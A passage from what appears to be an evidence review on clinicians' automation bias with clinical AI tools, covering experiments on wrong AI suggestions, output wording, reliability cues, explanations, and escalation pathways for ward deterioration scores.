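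If ward staff miss patients at the same rates as these students, then without the tool they would miss about 10 of the 20 patients who will have the event. With the tool, they would miss 1 of the 12 flagged patients and 6 of the 8 unflagged ones, or 7 in total. The tool would help overall, but staff would miss about two unflagged patients whom they would have noticed without it. On these assumptions, a tool has to catch more than about 41% of events to help overall, and one with Stanford's 20% sensitivity would do harm. The true figures could be very different, because nurses at a bedside are not students using a simulated prescribing system. Still, the calculation shows why a tool with low sensitivity could be worse than no tool.

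In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten mammogram readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they read 60 cases alone, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI did not mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it.

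On the 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, seeing the marks raised the readers' specificity from 21% to 39%, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. Each mark came with a score, and low scores may have reassured the readers. In one healthy case, where the highest score was 35%, the number of readers who wanted to recall the woman fell from six to two.

In both results, the readers recalled fewer women in the second round, so some of the change might be because they had become more cautious about recalls in general. Their eye movements suggest that the AI also contributed. They fixated slightly less often on cases with a missed cancer than they had when reading alone, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. This is weak evidence at most, because there were only ten readers and the changes in gaze were small.

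These two experiments provide some evidence for Karraz and Shahin's claim that clinicians take the absence of an alert as reassurance. The claim applies even to clinicians who know that the tool misses cases, and the students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment had been told that the software could be wrong. Neither experiment shows what the participants were thinking. They may have felt reassured, or they may have stopped searching because the software was searching for them.

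Some of the effect may remain when the tool is off. In a second experiment by Vicente and Matute, people who had worked with the faulty AI kept making its errors without it. Sánchez describes 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who began using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. In colonoscopies without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. Other changes could explain the drop, but a hospital should at least consider how well its staff would cope during a software failure.

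### Experience, time pressure, difficulty and earlier accuracy

More experienced clinicians seem to follow wrong output less often, but the size of the effect varies between experiments. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, very experienced radiologists were wrong on more than half the mammograms with wrong suggestions. In the aneurysm study, false marks did not change the ratings of the very experienced readers, but that group probably contained only three people. Rosbach and colleagues found that people with more years in the field relied somewhat less on the AI. Gaube and colleagues found that none of the personal characteristics they measured predicted who would follow wrong advice.

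The disagreement may partly reflect the kind of error each study tested. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, inexperienced radiologists were much more likely than very experienced ones to follow suggestions that made a mammogram look too suspicious. The aneurysm study also tested false alarms. An expert can examine a marked spot and recognise that it is harmless, but when the tool misses an abnormality, no mark draws her attention to it. This would explain why the experienced readers in Taib and colleagues' study handled false marks well and still missed more cancers. If so, a hospital can't rely on its senior staff to catch the patients its tool misses.

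The evidence that time pressure makes clinicians follow wrong output more often is weaker than the usual warnings suggest. Rosbach and colleagues gave experts ten seconds for half of the images. The experts made 19 bad changes with the limit and 19 without it. The average error in those estimates was larger with the limit (28 percentage points compared with 19), but there were so few estimates that the difference could easily be due to chance. The experts also moved slightly further towards the AI's number under time pressure, 54% of the way compared with 48%. Earlier research outside medicine found both more and less reliance on automation under time pressure. None of this research covered conditions like a night shift, where the pressure comes from the number of patients rather than a countdown.

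How hard the output is to check may matter more than how hard the task is. Lyell and colleagues varied the complexity of the prescribing task and added interruptions, but in every version students missed 75–79% of the errors that had no alert. Gaube and colleagues found some of the largest effects on X-rays with abnormalities behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where doctors often miss them. Vicente and Matute's participants could see the right answer from the colours, and followed the AI in only about a fifth of the samples where it was wrong.

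A tool's earlier accuracy should also affect how often people follow its wrong output, since they have less reason to check something that has always been right. Dratsch and colleagues started with ten correct suggestions to build trust, and Vicente and Matute kept errors out of the first ten samples. But neither experiment had a group that saw errors from the start, so we can't tell how much the accurate start contributed. Vicente and Matute found that participants who repeated more of the AI's errors rated it as more accurate. Trust may have caused the errors, or people who hadn't noticed the errors may have seen no reason to distrust the AI.

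Clinicians' stated trust in a tool is a poor guide to how they use it. Radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study rated advice as worse when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label did not affect their accuracy. A hospital whose staff say in a survey that they are sceptical of a tool therefore cannot assume they will catch its mistakes.

### How far the results apply to ward scores

In most of these experiments, the tool was wrong far more often than one in clinical use would be. Suggestions were wrong for 30% of the test mammograms in Dratsch et al., 25% of the X-rays in Gaube et al. and 50% of the cases for one group in Qazi et al. Researchers use high error rates because an experiment with one error in 200 cases would need a huge number of readings. But these rates make the tool look worse overall than it would be in practice.

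If the inexperienced radiologists would again be right 65% of the time alone, an AI that gives wrong suggestions for 30% of mammograms would lower that to about 62%, while one that gives wrong suggestions for 5% would raise it to about 77%. At an error rate of about 25%, they would do equally well with or without the AI. Real screening fits this pattern. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000, even though radiologists there are presumably as prone to automation bias as anywhere else.

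That calculation assumes that people are equally likely to follow a wrong suggestion whether errors are common or rare. But seeing an error every few cases gives people a reason to stay alert, and they may stop checking after months without one. The experiments could therefore overestimate the total harm and still underestimate the danger of each error when errors are rare.

Test sets also contain a larger share of sick patients than clinical practice does. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of women with and without cancer to study how high prevalence affects readers. Someone who expects half of patients to have cancer will probably respond differently to a flag, or to its absence, than a nurse who sees 2% of patients deteriorate.

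The type of output also differs. A radiologist who doubts a suggestion can look at the image again, and an expert panel can establish the right answer. A ward score predicts something that hasn't happened yet, so the nurse can only check whether the readings are right and how the patient looks. In most of the experiments, the tool suggested a diagnosis or category, while the ward tool gives a risk and leaves the decision to the user. A doctor who follows a false flag on the ward usually starts by examining the patient, which does much less harm than an unnecessary treatment.

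Experiments with numerical risks are rarer. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which general practitioners estimated patients' cancer risk and then moved 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate, much like the pathology experts. That is some evidence that anchoring also applies to predicted risks. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave radiology residents a numerical risk, but with a written interpretation next to it, so it can't isolate the effect of the number. Experiments in which ward staff see wrong deterioration scores are hard to find. (A simulation in intensive care comes up later, with the design of disagreement.)

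At the ward tool's higher threshold, only 1 in 5 flags is followed by the event, so staff will soon learn to doubt a flag. But 931 of the 939 patients without a flag will not have the event, so the absence of a flag will seem right more than 99% of the time. If people rely most on whatever has usually been right, staff are more likely to be misled by the absence of a flag than by a false one. This is a hypothesis, but it agrees with Taib and colleagues' results and with the alert fatigue that hospitals already report.

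A hospital can test on its own wards whether the absence of a flag makes staff less watchful. Before launch, while the tool runs with its output hidden from staff, the hospital can count how many of the patients who deteriorate without a flag had already been escalated by a worried nurse or doctor. It can repeat the count after launch. If staff escalated 5 of every 8 such patients before launch and only 3 of every 8 afterwards, across enough patients to rule out chance, the missing flags are probably making them less watchful.

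## Choose wording, timing and explanations that keep users checking

If that count shows staff becoming less watchful, the hospital can change the wording of the tool's output, when it appears, and what is shown beside the number. Researchers have tested all three kinds of change, nearly always on written cases rather than on wards. The trials so far support careful wording and warnings about the particular case better than they support explaining the prediction, which is the usual advice.

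### Describe the risk or give an instruction

An output such as "22% risk of intensive care or death" describes the patient and leaves the doctor to decide what to do. To decide, she has to think about the patient, which gives her a chance to notice if the output doesn't fit. She can skip that thinking when the output is an instruction such as "Start antibiotics".

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested both kinds of wording on 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line about men in mental health emergencies, and decided whether to send medical help or the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as African-American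 or Caucasian, and whether it presented him as Muslim.

One group decided without advice. The others saw advice from a language model that was either unbiased or trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice came either as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag for risk of violence.

Participants who worked alone showed no clear racial or religious bias. The table gives odds ratios for the clinicians who saw advice. A ratio of 1 means no effect on their odds of calling the police.

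| | Unbiased instruction | Biased instruction | Unbiased flag | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model suggested the police | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Man was African-American | 0.72 | 1.54 | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| Man was Muslim | 0.98 | 1.49 | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Clinicians followed biased instructions as readily as unbiased ones, so their own decisions became biased. Biased flags had no measurable effect on clinicians' decisions.

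The drawback is that flags also had less influence when the model was unbiased. Suppose clinicians would call the police in 30% of cases without the model's suggestion. An odds ratio of 2.74 would raise that to 54%, but the 1.57 for flags would raise it only to 40%, an increase less than half as large. Among the non-experts, even unbiased flags had no clear effect.

The same assumption gives a rough idea of when flags are worth using instead of instructions. Biased instructions would lead to police calls in 55% of cases and biased flags in 27%. If all the biased model's suggestions were wrong and all the unbiased model's were right, flags would prevent 28 bad calls for every 100 wrong suggestions and lose 14 good calls for every 100 right ones. Flags would then be better only if more than a third of suggestions were wrong, or if a bad call did more harm than a missed one. Real suggestions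 don't divide so neatly, but a hospital with an accurate tool should not assume that softer wording does no harm.

The experiment also changed more than the wording. Participants in the instruction groups were advised on every call to send either the police or medical help, while those in the flag groups saw nothing unless the model suggested the police. The biased model also suggested the police more often overall, which may have made its flags easier to discount. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the fall in racial bias, from 1.54 with instructions to 1.12 with flags, could be due to chance. The fall in how far clinicians followed the biased model, from 2.82 to 0.87, is much too large to be due to chance.

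A description can still mislead people who have nothing to compare it with. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 105 physicians to decide which of 60 fictitious patients should get a new drug. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as less sensitive. The labels were false, since 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

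The physicians saw each patient's outcome straight after deciding, so they could have discovered this, but they still treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56% of the others. For the 30 patients with the less favourable label, that gap means about 10 fewer treatments and 5 fewer recoveries. Nobody had told the physicians what to do, but they knew only the label about each patient, whereas Adam and colleagues' participants had an account of the call. The two experiments were very different, so comparing them only suggests that a bare red flag on a phone is a worse kind of description than a flag with the patient's readings under it.

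The number of possible actions a tool lists affects what users choose. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) gave 402 US physicians two written cases. In one, a patient with back pain wanted more oxycodone, and an alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug instead. When the alert named one such drug, 31% of physicians switched, compared with 55–59% when it named two, three or four. Across both cases, physicians chose an alternative 44% of the time when offered one and 62% when offered more than one.

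An influential earlier experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir found the opposite. In that experiment, 47% of participants chose an alternative when one was offered, and 28% did when two were offered. That result encouraged designers to keep lists short. The new trial is larger and covers a second case, so it deserves more weight.

Physicians picking at random from the options on the screen would have switched 50% of the time with one alternative, 67% with two and 80% with four. The actual switching rate stopped rising after two alternatives, so random picking explains the results poorly. Altinger and colleagues suggest that a longer list may act as an implicit recommendation. They also cite an experiment in which grouping aggressive treatments on one line and listing the preferred ones separately made physicians 11 percentage points less likely to choose an aggressive treatment.

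These findings don't show that longer lists lead to better decisions, because Altinger and colleagues wrote the cases so that every option, including the oxycodone, was reasonable. The study also didn't involve a predictive model. But if an alert lists three ways to escalate and one way to wait, its designer should expect more escalation, whether or not the patient needs it.

### Show the output before or after the clinician's own judgement

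A doctor who sees the output first may look for different things at the bedside. Gaube and colleagues suggest that advice can anchor doctors to a diagnosis and then draw their attention to features that support it. A doctor who forms her own view first can at least compare it with the output.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders. In the trial, 70 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate on diagnosis. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other group wrote down their own answers first, gave them to the AI along with the case, and could then revise them. In both groups, the AI could also summarize where it and the physician disagreed.

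| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Physicians who departed from the procedure | 0 of 27 | 6 of 43 |
| Physicians who did not question the AI further | 3 of 27 | 14 of 43 |

Physicians averaged 75% before they saw any AI output. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% CI −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% CI 1.1 to 16). *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, the 2026 review of 45 studies, found only one that tested the order of advice, and clinicians in that study also did better when they saw the AI first.

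Following the AI was usually a good policy in this test, so the results are weaker evidence against asking clinicians to judge first than they appear. The AI alone averaged 87%, compared with the physicians' own 75%, and Everett and colleagues planted no errors in its output. Any arrangement that made physicians follow the AI more would probably have raised their scores.

Suppose that a doctor and a tool disagree about 20 patients. The doctor sides with the tool in 80% of these cases if she sees its output first and in 50% if she makes her own judgment first, regardless of which of them is right. If the tool is right about 15 of the 20, seeing the output first gives 13 correct decisions and judging first gives 10. If the tool is right about only 5, seeing the output first gives 7 correct decisions and judging first still gives 10. The best order depends on how often the tool is right when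 the two disagree, which a hospital can measure while the tool runs without showing doctors its output.

Everett and colleagues also found that the physician's answers influenced the AI. They compared 29 cases from each group. When the AI had seen the physician's answers, its output contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had not, even though the researchers had told it to work independently. The physician would then get what looked like a second opinion but partly repeated their own answers. A ward score can have the same fault if the model uses doctors' orders or nurses' concerns as inputs, as the first Epic Sepsis Model did with antibiotic orders.

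### What a forced first judgement costs

A forced first judgement is a prompt that hides the output until the user has entered her own answer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded the six physicians who had not followed the procedure, the difference rose to 92 seconds, or about 15%.

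Those departures matter as much as the time. Some physicians gave the AI the case without their own answers, even though a facilitator was present throughout. On a ward, with nobody watching, more people would presumably bypass the prompt, for example by typing a full stop in the box.

In the trial, 95% of the physicians who had to answer first said they would use the tool in their daily work, compared with 96% of the others. But these physicians were volunteers with an interest in AI and a paid hour set aside, so their answers are weak evidence of how a nurse would feel about being prompted for the tenth time in a night.

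Writing down an answer first also did not always stop physicians from giving up a correct one. In the group that answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after the physician consulted the AI, and fell in 12.

Asking users how sure they are, as well as what they think, might help. The 2026 review describes two studies in which clinicians who were less confident in their first decision were more likely to switch to the AI's. Switching makes sense if unsure clinicians are more often wrong. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* supports this for chest X-rays of patients with possible acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The AI was often more accurate when physicians were unsure, and physicians were more accurate when the AI's confidence was low.

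In the same study, the best strategy was for the AI to read every X-ray first and pass only the uncertain ones to a physician. This did better than either the AI or the physicians working alone, and it saves time because physicians don't have to read every X-ray. But it would be a bad model for a ward, because if nurses checked only the patients whose scores were uncertain, nobody would check those who had wrongly been given a low score with high confidence.

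### Cues to how reliable the output is

A reliability cue shows the user how far to trust the output before she acts on it. It may describe the tool's general record or its reliability in the particular case. The general record can correct an overestimate of the tool's accuracy, but it doesn't help the user choose which outputs to doubt. A cue about the particular case can help her focus her checking on the outputs most likely to be wrong.

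Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested the two together in a preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The group's earlier trial showed that AI training did not stop physicians from following wrong advice. In the new study, the researchers gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases, each with a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation that they could choose to consult. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

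Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The rest also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models each gave a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the usual accuracy were 90%, an average rating of 85% would give a red light and 95% would give an orange one.

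Qazi and colleagues report that physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most encouraging result for any design in this section because the trial included wrong output and assigned the cues at random. But the interval is wide, and the true benefit could be too small to matter.

The 7.6-point gain is also an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three flawed recommendations, the gain on those would be about 15 points. It could be even larger if orange or red lights also discouraged physicians from following correct recommendations, which would lower the average. A hospital would want to know whether this happened, since most of a real tool's recommendations should be correct.

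The trial had two groups, so it can't show whether the accuracy figure, the traffic light or the combination made the difference. Separating their effects would take four groups, including one for each cue alone. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, since the accuracy figure was the same for every case. The 2026 review includes a study in which showing clinicians the AI's performance increased their trust in it, so a high accuracy figure could make users check less.

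The traffic light may also do worse outside the trial. People had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so other language models had a fair chance of detecting them. In practice, models trained on similar data may share the same mistake and all rate it highly, in which case the light would be orange or green when the user needed a warning.

Nurses can check the ward tool's warnings about old or missing readings more easily than a rating from a panel of models, because a red light from the panel means only "be careful".

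### The case for explanations and the experiments

An explanation is meant to show why a model gave a particular output. The case for explanations is that a model can be accurate for bad reasons, and a clinician who sees those reasons can reject the output. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of death in intensive care that treated a priest's visit as a strong sign that the patient would die soon. The visits helped predict death in the developers' data, but the model's predictions would be wrong in a hospital where priests visited more or fewer patients. Researchers found the pneumonia model's error about asthma in a similar way.

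Both discoveries came from people who had time to study the model. A doctor on a ward has only a few minutes to consider one explanation for one patient. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the FDA has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. The evidence so far mostly indicates that clinicians can't do this at the point of care.

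The largest direct test is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), by the group that later tested withheld predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 457 hospital clinicians to see AI predictions with or without explanations, in written cases of acute respiratory failure that included chest X-rays. The explanations were heatmaps, which colour the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. Each clinician saw three cases with predictions from a reasonably accurate model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One of the biased models predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

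Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The table shows how that changed, in percentage points.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With explanations, clinicians regained only about 2.3 of the 11.3 points of accuracy they lost when using the biased model, and that gain could be due to chance (95% CI −2.7 to 7.2). If explanations let clinicians catch a biased model, they should have regained nearly all of the loss. Even a gain at the top of the interval would leave them about 4 points less accurate than with no AI.

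In one case, the heatmap clearly highlighted the patient's bones, which reveal age, and largely left out the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have. To benefit from the heatmap, a clinician had to know what the colours meant, notice that they were in the wrong place, and conclude that the prediction was worthless. The sentence "This model is using the patient's age" would have spared clinicians most of that work, but the software would first have to detect that the model was doing this.

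In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested a kind of explanation that ward tools often use. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. For some patients, doctors saw an AI's suggested doses alone, and for others they also saw a list of the inputs that had contributed most to the suggestion. Compared with no advice, the suggestion alone shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour, and the suggestion with the list shifted them by 85 ml an hour.

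The list therefore added no influence. Sepsis has no agreed correct dose, so the experiment can't show whether the doctors were right to be influenced at all. It does show that doctors' opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its effect, because their ratings of how useful the lists were had no relation to how closely they followed the suggestions. Some doctors also complained that the listed inputs made no physiological sense, which might reflect a bad model or a real pattern that doctors don't usually see.

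An explanation may reassure people simply by being there. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment outside medicine in which people followed a system more when it gave explanations, and poor explanations had as much effect as good ones. They also cite a study of psychiatric prescribing in which explanations did not keep doctors from being misled by deliberately bad recommendations.

The 2026 review included 13 studies that compared clinicians' performance with and without explanations. Performance improved in 5, did not change in 6 and got worse in 2. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a typical null result. 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added, but the gain from adding the heatmap was not significant.

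A tally of studies is a crude measure because it gives small and large effects the same weight. It also mixes cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so an explanation that made clinicians accept all advice, right or wrong, would improve performance with an accurate AI and count as a success. More usefully, three studies found that explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained wrong advice, which is the effect a safeguard should have. Since explanations can have either effect, a buyer should ask for separate results on cases where the AI was wrong.

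### Explanations that a user can check

The kind of explanation probably accounts for some of these differences. Verifying a prediction means checking whether the model's information about the patient is right and whether the model uses it correctly. A nurse can often check the information at the bedside. She can rarely judge how the model used it, because she doesn't know what a correct model would have predicted from the same readings.

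| Explanation | What the user can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Readings used, with times | Whether each is correct, recent and from this patient | How the model weighs them |
| What-if: the score if one reading were different | Whether the score depends on a doubtful reading | Whether changing that reading would help the patient |
| Ranked list of inputs | Whether the inputs make clinical sense | Whether the ranking is right |
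| Heatmap | Whether the model used a relevant part of the image | What it concluded from that part |
| Written reasoning, step by step | Each stated fact and inference | Whether the model really reached its answer that way |
| Overall accuracy | Nothing about this patient | Everything about this prediction |

Some evidence suggests that explanations work better when readers can check them. The 2026 review found that explaining a particular decision improved performance or agreement more than describing a model and its accuracy in general terms. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues in which radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. Lists of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, although doctors are used to that format. A plausible reason is that readers can spot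 a false step in an argument but can't check the reasoning behind a bare list of diagnoses.

The evidence for what-if (counterfactual) explanations is weaker. In one experiment with 118 non-experts, participants understood these explanations better than two other kinds and were more satisfied with them. They also trusted them more, which is not an advantage if the output is wrong.

An explanation should help the doctor check the score. Suppose that the woman whom the ward tool flagged after physiotherapy had a breathing rate of 30 and a risk of 22%. A ranked list that puts "breathing rate" first is accurate but gives the doctor no reason to doubt the score. The line "Breathing rate 30 at 14:00; at 16, this score would be 2%" shows that almost the whole score rests on one reading. The doctor repeats the reading and gets 16, and the tool rescores the patient at 2%.

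The same line could mislead a doctor who read it as treatment advice. A large dose of morphine would also lower the breathing rate and the score, while putting the patient in much greater danger. A what-if shows how the score changes when an input changes, so staff can safely use it to question a measurement but not to choose a treatment. The ward tool should therefore attach it only to readings that staff can repeat.

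Every addition also takes attention from something else. *Aligning incentives*, a commentary, warns that adding AI output to an already crowded record may make decisions worse by using up the clinician's limited capacity to think. A clinician on a night shift is unlikely to read a display that explains 31 inputs.

### The ward tool's choices

For a patient above the higher threshold, the ward tool's message now reads:

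> **22% risk of intensive care or death by 14:00 tomorrow** (ward average 2%)
>
> The breathing rate was 30 at 14:00, up from 16 at 10:00. If it were still 16, this score would be 2%.
>
> **Repeat the breathing rate and examine the patient.** About 20 in 100 patients flagged at this level go to intensive care or die within 24 hours of scoring.

The message describes the risk and gives instructions only for checks. Adam and colleagues' results suggest that staff would follow an instruction such as "start antibiotics" too readily when the flag was wrong, and 4 in 5 flags are not followed by the event. If the message only described the risk, staff might do too little when the flag was right. The message can firmly instruct staff to take observations, because an unnecessary set takes five minutes.

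The tool shows at most two readings and one what-if. It includes the readings because staff who see only a flag have nothing to compare with the patient, as in the experiment by Vinas and colleagues. It leaves out the ranked list of inputs because Nagendran and colleagues found that such a list made no difference. The what-if is supported mainly by the reasoning about the physiotherapy patient and has little direct evidence, so it should be removed first if testing shows that staff ignore or misread it.

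The last line is the general accuracy cue, and any warning about old or missing readings is the case-specific cue. The 2026 trial supports combining the two kinds of cue. The output has no traffic light for confidence because the trial's light came from models that assessed written advice, and nobody has shown that an equivalent would work for a risk score.

The tool doesn't require the doctor to give her own judgement before it shows a red alert. Once her phone buzzes, she knows the tool has rated the patient high risk, so her judgement would not be independent, and asking for it would delay an urgent visit.

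When a nurse enters a set of observations, the screen displays the question "Are you worried about this patient?", with no answer filled in, before it shows the new score. Nurses therefore also give a judgement on patients who are never flagged. On a 30-bed ward with six rounds of observations a day, five seconds for each answer adds up to 15 minutes of nursing time. The nurse's answer is only partly independent, because she may remember the previous score or come to press "no" out of habit.

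The model does not use the nurse's answer to calculate the risk. Including it might make the score more accurate, but the doctor would then mistake the nurse's worry and the raised score for two separate warnings, when the worry had partly caused the rise. The screen shows the answer and the score side by side, and a "yes" beside a score of 1% is a reason to go and check the patient.

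## Attach a response to each level of risk

The ward tool's message now includes a request to measure the breathing rate again and examine the patient, but not who should do this or by when, so the man with pneumonia could still go untreated. For each level of risk, a response pathway must specify who receives the output, what that person does first, how soon, who takes over if nobody responds, and who closes the alert.

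### The NEWS2 ladder

NEWS2 gives points for breathing rate, oxygen saturation, use of extra oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. The Royal College of Physicians published it in 2017 and attached a response to each range of total scores.

| NEWS2 score | Observations at least | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Routine monitoring |
| 1–4 | Every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to observe more often or escalate |
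| 3 in any one measure | Hourly | The nurse informs the medical team, who review the patient |
| 5–6 | Hourly | The nurse immediately informs the medical team and requests an urgent assessment by someone competent in acute illness |
| 7 or more | Continuous | The nurse immediately informs a senior doctor, and a team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment |

The woman who had just walked back from physiotherapy had a breathing rate of 30, which scores 3 points. On the ladder, that alone calls for hourly observations and a medical review. A pulse of 115 would add 2 points and make the review urgent. After ten minutes' rest, she scored 0. The ladder is as vulnerable to a bad reading as the ward tool, so a pathway should usually start by repeating the observations.

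The ladder is a good model because a higher score brings more frequent observations and a more senior responder. But the table uses "immediately" and "urgent" instead of specific times, and it has no rule for who acts if the doctor fails to come or who decides that the episode is over. Each hospital has to add those times and rules itself.

### The Epic index at 11 hospitals

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, linked high scores on the Epic Deterioration Index to its rapid response team. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a score of 60 or more sends the team a text message with the main reason for the alert. The group chose to alert the team rather than the treating doctor or bedside nurse to avoid delays and extra administrative work. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) adds that the software withholds the message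 if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours.

Nahass, Hanna and colleagues studied 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 of the group's hospitals and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2026. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% before the alerts to 18.6% after. Rapid response calls rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of stays, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

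The adjusted odds ratio for death was 0.82. Applied to the original death rate of 23.1%, it gives about 19.8%, or 14% fewer deaths, though it is easy to misread as 18% fewer. The death rate therefore fell by about 3.3 percentage points after adjustment, compared with 4.5 before, so differences between the earlier and later patients seem to account for roughly a quarter of the unadjusted improvement.

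In a before-and-after study, the alert's measured effect also includes the effect of anything else that improved at the same time. The group was still completing its move to Epic's record system when the tool went live, and staff may improve as they get used to new software, even without an alert. Statistical adjustment can only remove differences that the researchers measured.

Patients who scored 55 to 59 were nearly as sick as those who scored 60, but they did not trigger the alert, and their adjusted odds of death did not change. If better staffing or a milder winter had caused the fall in deaths, these patients should have benefited too. The alert is therefore a more likely cause, although a band only five points wide may contain too few patients to reveal a modest improvement.

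The check doesn't rule out a change in who reaches 60. Suppose that before launch, 23 of 100 patients above the threshold die and 10 of 100 just below it die. After launch, staff take observations more often and catch more brief spikes, which moves 10 patients, one of whom dies, from the lower group to the upper group. Mortality falls to 24 in 110, or 21.8%, in the upper group and stays at 10% in the lower group, but the total number of deaths is still 33.

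The reduction in deaths seems too large to come from the extra rapid response calls alone. Per 100 stays, there were about 12 more calls and 3.3 fewer deaths, so more than one in four of the extra calls would have to have saved a life. The team may also have reached some patients earlier than it otherwise would have, and trained ward staff may have treated patients better. Some of the remaining difference is probably due to confounding.

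Stanford's study of the same index had a stronger design. Gallo and colleagues compared patients just above the threshold of 65 with patients just below it, who should have been very similar apart from the alert. Using this regression discontinuity design, they estimated that the alert and team meeting reduced escalations by 10.4 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise and applies only to patients with scores near 65.

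Stanford counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, because an earlier meeting on the ward was meant to prevent it. At RWJBarnabas the call was the treatment, so more calls counted as success. A hospital has to decide before launch whether it wants more calls or fewer, or it could present a change in either direction as an improvement.

### COMPOSER and the bedside nurse

COMPOSER, the sepsis tool that can withhold a score, alerts nurses in two emergency departments in San Diego (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*). The alert appears when a nurse opens the chart of a patient whose score is above the threshold. It shows the main factors behind the score and offers three replies: no infection suspected, treatment already in progress, or "will notify MD immediately". The last reply lets the nurse message the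 doctor from the same screen.

Each nurse got fewer than two alerts a month on average. Nurses chose to notify the doctor in about 55% of cases and left only 5.9% of alerts unanswered. Any reply silenced the alert for 8 hours if the nurse suspected no infection and for 12 hours otherwise.

The reported benefit is a 1.9 percentage point reduction in mortality among patients with sepsis (95% CI 0.3 to 3.5). But mortality fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3% before launch to 9.5% after. The other 1.1 points, more than half the benefit, depend on a statistical model's prediction that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without the alert. A rise is plausible because the five months after launch were mostly winter.

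The alert may also have changed which patients counted as having sepsis, because the definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics. About 7.2 patients a day met it before launch and about 7.9 afterwards. If the extra patients were mild cases who all survived, mortality among the rest was about 10.5%, almost the same as before. But Boussina and colleagues' measures of severity did not change, which is evidence against this explanation, and winter infections could account for the extra cases. Deaths also fell significantly at only one of the two sites, and the study had no comparison department without the alert.

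### Kaiser Permanente and the remote nurse

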